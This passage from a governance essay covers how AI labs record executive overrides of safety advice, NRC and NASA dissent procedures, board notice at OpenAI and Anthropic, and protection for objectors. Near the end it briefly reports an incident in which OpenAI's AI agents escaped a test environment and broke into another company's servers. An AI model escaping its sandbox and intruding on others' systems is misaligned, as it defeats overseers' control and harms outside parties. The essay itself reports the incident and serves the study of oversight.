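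Lawyers have a more serious worry, which is that the record could be used against the company in court. If a model helps someone commit mass murder, the victims' families will sue, and a signed document showing that the chief executive knew about the filter and released the model anyway could be the most damaging exhibit at the trial. Moreno's line about $40 million in contracts would hurt the company if it were read to a jury. A company might reasonably ask why it should create evidence for its opponents.

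Evidence of an override will exist even if the lab keeps no formal record. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers questioned former executives under oath about conversations from years earlier, and jurors had to decide whose memory to trust. Chat messages and emails also survive, and they tend to be blunter than a formal record. Without a record, an executive who had a good reason to overrule safety staff in 2027 may be unable to prove it in 2030.

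A record can also protect the person who signs it. If the evidence at the time supported the decision, the record shows that the executive read the advice, took it seriously and put other protections in place. British officials push for ministerial directions because the letters protect them. Marks has still been criticized, but because of his memo, his critics can't claim he hid the reviewers' objections or failed to explain himself.

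These replies don't entirely remove the worry. An executive with a poor reason is safer with no record, and the company's lawyers have to plan for its worst decisions too. Some executives would avoid having an override to record by pressing safety staff to change their advice. The public gains most from records of the decisions that the company would least like to defend. A company that lets executives choose whether to fill in the form should expect them to record mostly good decisions.

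## Hearing and recording dissent before the decision takes effect

The executive who overrules safety staff also writes the override record, so it gives the executive's side. If the staff think the record misstates their advice or gives bad reasons for rejecting it, they can add a dissent record, a statement of their disagreement that is kept with the decision. But the dissent record can affect the decision only if someone other than the executive considers it while the decision can still be changed.

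The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two written procedures for hearing and recording staff dissent. NASA created its own procedure after losing a second space shuttle in 2003.

### Refusing to sign a draft at the NRC

Several NRC employees usually have to sign a document before the agency issues it. Under a procedure the NRC adopted in November 2020, the document's author and anyone assigned to contribute to, review or sign it can file a non-concurrence if they disagree with the draft (NRC, 2020). Other employees need a manager's permission to file one, and contractors can't use the procedure.

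The objector fills in a form with the reasons for the objection and a proposed alternative. The objector's supervisor adds comments and may join the objection. A senior manager, normally one level above the person who will sign the document, then takes charge of the response. That manager's coordinator and the objector agree on a summary of the disputed points, which makes it harder for managers to answer a weaker objection than the one the objector made.

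The form then goes to everyone on the signature list, and anyone who has already signed can withdraw their agreement. Before the Challenger launch, a rule like this would have sent the engineers' objection to the senior officials who never heard it.

The document normally can't go out until the senior manager has signed the response. In rare cases it can go out sooner, but the person signing the document must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the procedure. The NRC also tells managers not to hold objectors accountable for the delay.

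The weak point is the senior manager, who is in the same chain of command as the person signing and may be just as keen to issue the document. Objectors also get a written answer only if they tick a box asking for one. If they change their minds, the agency keeps the form but removes every sign of the objection from the document.

When a document goes to the five commissioners who head the NRC, the non-concurrence form has to go with it. In a recent paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence against a change in how inspectors screen out minor findings. The commissioners approved changes to that screening on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). If these were the same changes, the commissioners approved them over an objection they knew about before they voted.

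### Challenging a decision already made

An NRC employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion on a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) set a target of 135 business days, or about six months, for deciding each one: 10 days for screening, 10 for attempting an informal settlement, 10 for choosing a panel, 75 for the panel's report and 30 for the final decision.

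The panel normally has three members, including one from a list that the objector may supply. The chair normally comes from outside the office deciding the case. Panelists should have no authority over the objector and, if possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. They interview whomever they need to and should not consider the objector's possible motives.

However, the panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and has a stake in the outcome. Under the 2023 rules, an employee who lost could appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reported directly to them.

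The objector can ask the NRC to publish the file, but management decides whether to do so. The agency posts closed cases on an internal website and keeps the files for 30 years. It doesn't accept wholly anonymous filings under this procedure, but an employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned objection to a manager who agrees to file it and relay questions and answers.

Filing a differing professional opinion with the NRC doesn't automatically suspend the decision, though senior officials can act at once if public safety seems to be in immediate danger. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant, where one of the two emergency diesel generators serving a reactor exploded during a test. The license let the reactor run for 10 days with only one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC agreed. Staff filed differing professional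 opinions against the approval. At the pace the NRC set in 2023, they would have waited about 190 calendar days for an answer, about three times the 62 days allowed, so their objections could have improved only later decisions.

### One changed outcome in 25 appeals

In a 2025 report to Congress, the NRC counted 63 differing professional opinions since 2008, or fewer than four a year. Objectors appealed 25 of the decisions, and one appeal changed the outcome. The agency concluded that appeals weren't worth the resources they used.

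The figures are weaker evidence than they look. The officials who heard the appeals ran the agency whose decision was in dispute, so the low success rate could mean that the first decisions were sound or that the appeals weren't independent. An office director who expects an appeal may also decide more carefully the first time. And with only 25 appeals, a true success rate of one in ten would still produce one success or none more than a quarter of the time.

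The success rate of appeals also omits objections that worked at an earlier stage. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, notes that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle in ordinary conversation. Harrison gathered more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly complained that the procedures didn't work well, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about the effort they took. An agency that listens only to its managers will therefore speed up its procedure without making it fairer.

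Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC should keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to get an answer. That position is reasonable for an employer, but it sets a low standard, because an AI company that adopted it could run a dissent procedure for years without finding out whether its panels had caught a mistake.

### What NRC staff feared

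Staff may raise few objections because they have little to object to, or because they are afraid. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported on an internal survey from the previous year, in which 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after formally objecting. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and some of the poor reviews may have been deserved, so the true rate of retaliation could be much lower.

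Broader surveys also found that many staff feared retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 68% of NRC employees surveyed in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone getting a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. Utility Dive reported that staff in a leaked 2018 study said they had lost promotions because they used the agency's procedures.

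The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* compares the NRC's own staff with workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant that the regulator kept shut until 2004, partly because of its poor safety culture. In a survey at the plant, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. In a separate survey of NRC staff, 69% were willing to use the agency's dissent procedures, and 18% expected that raising a concern would hurt their careers. The questions differed, and using a formal procedure takes more courage than talking to a manager, so the similar percentages are less damning than the group suggests, though they still left the NRC in a weak position to criticize the plant.

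### Faster answers in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 ADVANCE Act directed the NRC to ensure that staff objections affect its decisions and schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. Non-concurrences had been taking an average of 59 business days. In its 2025 report, the NRC announced targets of 20 days for non-concurrences and 30 days for differing professional opinions, and said it would end appeals.

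It also planned to sort objections by significance. Staff would document low-significance objections and close them without further action, review medium-significance ones, and transfer the most serious to other procedures. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) likewise recommended matching the response to the issue's safety significance.

By March 2026 the targets were even shorter, at 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency's executive director, Mike King, said staff used the procedures about ten times a year or fewer, and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant". Two trial runs averaged 7.5 business days. Much of the time saved should come from letting the people who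 handle an objection work on nothing else until they finish, without adding any burden on the objector.

King said the changes wouldn't make reviews less thorough. Two quick trials can't establish that, because nobody yet knows whether a slower review would have reached a different answer.

Sorting by significance is riskier, because the two sides often disagree about how significant a problem is. If managers rate an issue as minor and an engineer objects that it could kill people, a screening tool built on the same assumptions as the managers' rating will close the objection without a hearing.

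The NRC is making these changes while losing experienced people. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. It also reported that President Trump had fired a commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. A dissent panel needs experts who had no part in the disputed decision, and such experts become harder to find as a workforce shrinks.

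### The images nobody took of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge. The shuttle broke up and all seven astronauts died.

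The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three separate requests for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. The first came from the head of the group that analyzed launch film. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers assessing the damage, made another when he emailed his manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked colleagues, but not Rocha's team, whether anyone had a formal requirement for such images. She found nobody who did, and the request to the Defense Department was canceled.

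Rocha then drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it up the chain of command. His team assessed the damage without pictures, and the managers who heard its conclusions learned little about how uncertain those conclusions were.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe before they could get the images they needed to prove it. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had likewise been expected to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally a launch had to be proven safe. The board also found that NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings but stayed passive.

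Columbia's managers refused a request for evidence, and without it nobody could make a firm recommendation. Nobody had recommended against landing, so the managers did not overrule a recommendation. An AI company's dissent procedure therefore has to cover refusals to run a test or allow more time for one, as well as decisions to release a model. Columbia also shows the danger of sorting objections by significance. Managers had come to regard foam strikes as a problem for maintenance between flights, so a screening tool that relied on their judgment would probably have given Rocha's concern a low rating.

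### A second chain of command

The board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually settled on technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, senior specialists whose funding doesn't come from the program they oversee. They report through their own chain of command, which meets the program's chain only near the top of the agency.

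Under NASA's rules, an employee who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent asking higher management to review it. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts, their positions and their reasons, then take the dispute to the next level of management in both chains of command. Unresolved disputes can go as high as NASA's administrator. Management records its decision, gives the dissenter a copy and keeps it with the program's records. In an urgent case, the two sides can present their arguments orally and do the paperwork afterwards.

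At NASA, the program manager can go ahead before a dissent is resolved, but has to tell the next level up in both chains.

Harrison also compared the NRC's procedures with NASA's. Both agencies gave staff some way to object anonymously, but only NASA had an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps people resolve disputes informally. Harrison recommended that the NRC add one. A better form can't fix most of the problems he found, which were in how people treated each other during a dispute.

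The system had an early public test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, were "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

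This is one of the few well-documented overrides that turned out well, though the safe return doesn't prove Griffin right. Anyone could see who had objected, who had decided and why the objectors were willing to let the flight go ahead.

### Starliner's empty return

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first crewed flight. Its propulsion system leaked helium, and five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. The astronauts had planned to stay about a week. NASA spent the summer deciding whether to bring them home in Starliner or leave them there until a SpaceX capsule could collect them.

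Boeing argued that Starliner was safe. NASA's engineers disagreed among themselves, and managers acknowledged this publicly in early August. On 24 August, after a review by the agency's top officials, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX the following March.

Compared with the Columbia disaster, the system worked. The doubts reached the people deciding, who chose the cautious option without requiring the engineers to prove that the capsule would fail.

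NASA's later investigation report, published in February 2026, was less flattering. The agency classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticized leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware. He said that arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional while the astronauts were still in orbit. Staff told investigators about shouting in meetings, and some felt that managers dismissed views that didn't fit the outcome they wanted.

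Dissent was heard in 2024, but some of the people who voiced it suffered for it and may be slower to speak next time. A company that judges its procedure only by whether the right side won would miss this. It should also ask the objectors privately afterwards whether they would object again.

NASA also had plenty of time. Eleven weeks passed between Starliner's docking and the decision, and the crew was safe on the station throughout. Columbia's entire flight lasted 16 days. An AI company planning a release on Monday may feel it has even less time, but it can usually postpone the release, whereas Columbia couldn't stay in orbit for long.

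### Choosing a procedure for an AI company

#### Should an objection stop the clock?

If an objection is only filed, the release can happen before anyone reads it, as could have happened at Palo Verde. If an objection stops the release indefinitely, a single employee has a veto, and OpenAI's worry about safety staff filibustering becomes reasonable. A short pause that ends automatically avoids both problems. If a company makes 30 releases a year and staff challenge five of them, pausing each for three days, the delays total 15 days.

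The length of the pause should depend on whether the company can undo the release. Within a day or so, it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights. If the company plans to publish the weights, the pause should last until the objector has had a full answer. If an emergency forces an executive to go ahead sooner, the executive should first have to notify someone more senior or independent. NASA and the NRC each require a version of this.

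#### Names

A signed objection is more useful to a panel because the panelists can ask the objector what a test result means, but anonymity protects people who wouldn't otherwise speak. If only four people ran the biology tests, though, leaving a memo about those tests unsigned won't hide who wrote it. The NRC's arrangement, in which a manager files the objection and passes messages, is a sensible compromise for larger teams. The company could also give the objector's name to the panel and omit it from everyone else's copies.

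#### Choosing the panel

An executive or objector who chooses the whole panel can fill it with people who already agree with them, perhaps without meaning to. Neither side has a majority if the panel has one member from the objector's list, one chosen by the executive, and a chair from outside the product's chain of command. The objector's list also helps find people with the right expertise, because the person who found an obscure problem often knows who else understands it.

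The chair should decide how serious the objection is, because the executive's view of its seriousness is part of the dispute. The panel should also get a written answer, which Anthropic doesn't promise to staff who comment on its Risk Reports.

Finding someone above the decision-maker is harder. An NRC manager or a NASA program manager has several layers of management above them, but a chief executive has only the board. A panel of employees can make a chief executive reconsider and can record its conclusions, but it can't overrule the chief executive, who sets its members' pay.

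### A dissent over one weekend

At the hypothetical lab with the leaky pathogen filter, the chief executive, Ana Moreno, is relying on a second filter that engineers partly tuned on the requests they used to test it. A safety engineer thinks the filter will do much worse on new requests.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 17:40 | Moreno signs. The safety committee and the people who ran the tests receive the override record immediately. |
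| Saturday, 12:00 | Deadline for objections. The engineer files one page, asks for a test on new requests and names two possible panelists. |
| Saturday, 16:00 | Three panelists, drawn from a list of people on call, agree with the engineer on the question they will answer. |
| Sunday, 16:00 | The panel reports to Moreno and the engineer. Any panelist who disagrees adds a paragraph. |
| Sunday, 20:00 | Moreno answers in writing. The objection, the report and her answer join the override record. |
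| Monday, 09:00 | The release goes ahead, changes or stops. If the panel needs longer, it can extend the pause once, by 48 hours. |

The panel can settle this dispute in a weekend because the question is narrow. The two filters together will miss 2.5% of dangerous requests if the second works as well as it did in the original tests, and about 11% if it works only half as well. In a test of 200 new dangerous requests, they would miss about 5 in the first case and about 22 in the second. If the panel treats 12 or more misses as a failure, it will reach the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time in either case. The test needs requests that the lab's engineers have never seen, so the lab should write all 200 in advance and lock them away.

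Other questions take longer than a weekend to answer. The committee had set a 2% limit on the miss rate, and reliably distinguishing a rate of 2.5% from 2% would take roughly 5,000 requests. A fast procedure favors objectors who can point to a quick test over someone like Rocha, who suspected serious damage but needed evidence that only others could collect.

A fast review is also less independent. The panelists will be whoever is on call, probably colleagues of the people who built the model, and there is no time to bring in an outside expert who has never seen the system. The engineer has 18 hours to write the objection, most of them overnight. Nobody can appeal before Monday. The NRC allowed its panels 75 business days to report, and although much of that was probably waiting time, the panels used some of it to read, interview people and reconsider their views.

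The panel should therefore be free to report that it can't tell by Sunday. The company needs to decide in advance what happens then, because otherwise the launch will go ahead on schedule by default. If the release is hard to undo, the company should wait until the objection is answered. If the company can withdraw the model within hours, it could give a few customers access while the panel finishes its work, as long as someone other than Moreno can shut off that access.

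## Telling the board in time to reverse the decision

At the hypothetical lab with the leaky pathogen filter, the panel reviews the engineer's objection and reports to Ana Moreno, the chief executive who made the decision. If she reads the report and still wants to release the model on Monday, only the board of directors can stop her.

The directors can't reverse the decision unless they know about the dispute, and Moreno has little reason to tell them. The override record should therefore go to them automatically when she signs it, with the safety committee's recommendation in its original words. They need time before the release to question the people who wrote the recommendation, without Moreno on the call, because after the release they can only withdraw a model that customers already have. They also need the legal power to halt the release.

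### OpenAI's committee, from advice to authority

When OpenAI (2024) set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, it appointed four directors: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the committee would examine. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science. It was useful to include the people who ran the safety work, but they worked for Altman and would have had to criticize his decisions in front of him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

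After the committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes, the company restructured the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published that September, describes an independent committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. It would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.

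In that announcement, OpenAI described one review, in which the committee looked at the company's criteria for judging whether its o1 model was fit to launch and at the results of the safety evaluations. OpenAI didn't say whether the committee asked for any changes, so a reader can't tell whether it searched hard for problems or merely listened to a presentation. An annual count of the releases that the committee reviewed, delayed or changed would help.

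### Visibility is not notice

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the committee "will be given visibility into processes", and it can ask OpenAI's leadership for reports. Visibility into a process is much weaker than notice of a decision. Suppose the directors can open a folder where the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) files its recommendations. If the chief executive rejects one, nobody has to tell the directors, and they will find out only if one of them checks the folder. A duty to notify would require someone to send them the recommendation and the rejection, and an auditor could later check when the message was sent.

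The briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 come closer to notifying the board in time to reverse a decision. But management gives the briefings, and can describe the test results accurately without mentioning that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wanted to wait. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 had made a similar complaint, because he reportedly told them of three safety approvals when there had been only one.

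### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, reviewed the change, and both obtained conditions before agreeing not to object.

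The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and confirms that it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum describes this as authority the committee "has and will continue to have", so the agreement didn't create the power, but it did make it harder to remove. OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework alone, but the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute about it.

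The memorandum keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but lets the chair attend all its meetings. The chair also receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they get about safety and security. This is a strong right, but it has one large gap, because the chair won't learn of an override from the directors if management hasn't told them about it.

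OpenAI also promised a contract that might close the gap by giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If every major release needs the committee's approval, management has to tell the committee about each one. But the memorandum ties this right to the committee's job of overseeing "processes and practices", so the committee might approve only the procedure for releases, and individual releases would go ahead unless it stepped in. The contract should make clear whether each release needs approval. OpenAI has to give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require the company to publish it.

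The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security, and to ignore what a delay would cost shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements, considers this the most important. Directors could not approve an override on the grounds that a launch was worth a lot of money. The chief executive could still argue that a delay would let less careful competitors take the lead, since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. That may sometimes be right, but the chief executive could argue it for every launch.

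Delaware required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Both states also wanted notice of changes. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control. The memorandum requires "advance notice" of a material change to the SSC's authority but doesn't specify a number of days, so one day might be enough.

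In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he counts toward Delaware's two directors. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

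### Anthropic's trust and its power over directors

Anthropic's equivalent of an outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted one because its status as a public benefit corporation lets it weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make its directors directly accountable to the public.

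The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock that generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. This is an awkward way to stop a release, because trustees who learned of an override on Friday would have to replace enough directors for the new board to give the chief executive different instructions by Monday. More likely they would phone him, and he would listen because they could replace the directors later.

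OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on a power as drastic as firing the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman returned four days after the board fired him, following an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Directors who can halt a single release can act without risking their own positions or the whole company.

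The trust has some smaller powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a profile from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust's right to advance notice of certain important actions by the board. A chief executive's decision to release a model isn't an action by the board, so this right probably wouldn't cover an override. Since Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in April 2026, it has also had to brief the trust regularly. Under the same revision, the trust can order an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

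An outside review is too slow to affect an imminent launch. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the trustees could wait more than five weeks for those comments. The company hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

#### When Anthropic points to its competitors

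The RSP requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report in one situation, when comparison with the risks from other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic relies on this comparison and judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report must describe how competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own and how that affected the conclusion. It must also list what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation, so trustees would have specific claims to question.

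But the rule applies only to the report. Risk Reports cover models that are already public, and Anthropic doesn't specify that approval must come before release. The trustees could vote on a model that millions of people had been using for weeks. Requiring their approval before release would make the rule a real check.

In other cases Anthropic informs the board and the trust "promptly" after the decision. The policy is more precise about suspected breaches of its own rules. The board gets a quarterly update on every report of a possible breach, and prompt notice if the company concludes that a report is true and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic could sensibly extend this arrangement to overrides. At present an override wouldn't qualify, because an executive who rejects safety advice may not have broken any rule.

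### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors in October, but one of its seats was empty. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust's directors therefore did not then have a majority.

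Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, and preferred shareholders elected the third. Under the October filing, the seven founders, including the chief executive, jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them choose all three. This protects the company from investors who might want faster releases, but it also gives the chief executive a say in choosing those directors.

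The founders may be able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The protection the trust provides would then depend on the staff. They might side with colleagues whose safety advice the chief executive had rejected, but in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how strong the trust is, because its governing agreement is secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. An older post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points out that such an agreement could easily leave trustees without practical power even if its drafters meant well. Anthropic could answer that worry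 by publishing the agreement.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust elected both, so they would be natural people to notify of overrides. It is less clear whether they would have any formal role in a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board.

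If an override did reach Anthropic's directors, they would judge it by a different standard from OpenAI's directors. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects, and Anthropic has published no exception for safety decisions. They may therefore count lost revenue as a reason to let an override stand, which OpenAI's directors may not do.

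### Are directors able to judge an override?

Directors depend on management for most of what they know. Automatic notice partly solves this, because directors get the record even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. It doesn't help if someone has already pressed the safety staff to soften their advice. To learn about that, directors have to meet the staff privately and choose whom they meet. OpenAI's promise of contact with "representatives" of the safety teams doesn't specify who picks them. If management does, the directors may never meet the person with the strongest objection.

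Many directors also lack technical knowledge. Kolter and Christiano have it, but the SSC's other members in 2024 were a technology executive, a general and a former corporate lawyer. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists Stubbs's three colleagues as the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

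Directors need less technical expertise when the override record is good. A former central banker can see that the miss rate in Moreno's record is above the safety committee's limit, and can press her to explain it. Expertise becomes essential when the dispute is about whether to trust the tests at all, as it would be with a model that hides its reasoning. For those cases, directors need their own expert on call, paid from a budget that the chief executive doesn't control.

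Financial pressure is harder to deal with. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Directors who sit only on the Foundation's board are better placed to resist that pressure, but the Foundation owns about 26% of the company, so a delay that hurts the company also costs the Foundation money. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) emphasized when Ben Bernanke joined them.

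A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic still has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become the company's chief global affairs officer, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Anthropic could remove this incentive by barring trustees from working for the company for two years after they leave the trust.

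### Choosing what the directors hear about

Directors who are told about every safety recommendation will read very little of what they receive and miss the important cases. Suppose safety staff make 400 recommendations a year and executives overrule 40 of them. A ten-page file on every recommendation would give the directors 4,000 pages to read, while a one-page record of each override would give them 40. If ten of the overrides involve severe risks, the directors have to act quickly about ten times a year, which is manageable for people with other jobs.

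A company could sort its notices as follows. The casualty and damage figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

| When directors hear | What triggers the notice | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | An override on a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage; any override of advice about a release that the company can't undo; any bypass | It waits until 48 hours after the directors have the complete file |
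| Within one business day | Any other override, including each renewal of an earlier one | It goes ahead, and the directors can reverse it |
| Every quarter | A list of all recommendations, marking those that staff withdrew or softened after talking to management | No effect |

The chair of the safety committee, not the executive, should decide which row applies. A cautious chair will send some notices that prove unimportant, so the directors should check each quarter whether the immediate notices deserved their attention. If most did not, the directors can raise the threshold for sending them, as long as they publish the change.

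Bypasses belong in the first row even when the model looks harmless, because without a review nobody knows whether it is. A bypass produces no override record to trigger the notice, so the release system has to send the notice whenever engineers try to release a model that has no completed review on file.

Two directors should be on call at any time, and either should be able to extend the wait by another 48 hours. A longer halt should require a majority of the board's safety committee, so that no single director has a veto. If neither director answers, the company could release a model that runs on its own servers, since the board can still withdraw it, but should hold back a model whose weights it plans to publish. In an emergency, such as a security patch that can't wait, the executive could act immediately and notify the directors at the same time.

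Moreno's release belongs in the first row, because a pathogen could kill far more than 50 people. The directors would get her record at 17:40 on Friday and could spend Saturday talking to the safety committee and the engineer. But the panel doesn't report until Sunday afternoon, and Moreno doesn't answer until 20:00 that day. Under her original schedule, the directors would have 13 hours to consider both, most of them overnight. With the 48-hour wait, the model can't go out before Tuesday evening, or in practice Wednesday morning. If the $40 million in contracts runs for a year and the customers accept a late start, those two days cost the lab about $220,000.

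## Protecting the people who object

The directors of the hypothetical lab can question Ana Moreno over the weekend only because her safety committee made a written request for a 30-day delay. If its members had been afraid to object, they might have only mentioned the problem in conversation, or written that they had "some concerns about the filter". Moreno would then have had no request to override, and the directors would not have heard about the problem.

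Staff have reason to be careful about objecting internally. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. According to those figures, people had first reported the problem inside their company in 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. The groups probably differ, and a company can't punish someone for a tip it never hears about, so it is uncertain how much reporting internally raises the risk. But a company that wants override records is asking its staff to routinely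 take the route that looks riskier, usually under their own names.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's first explanation, that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

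A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. Each also posted a short account on X.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The head of safety called him to a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood.

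Wang said OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. According to the letter, she accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

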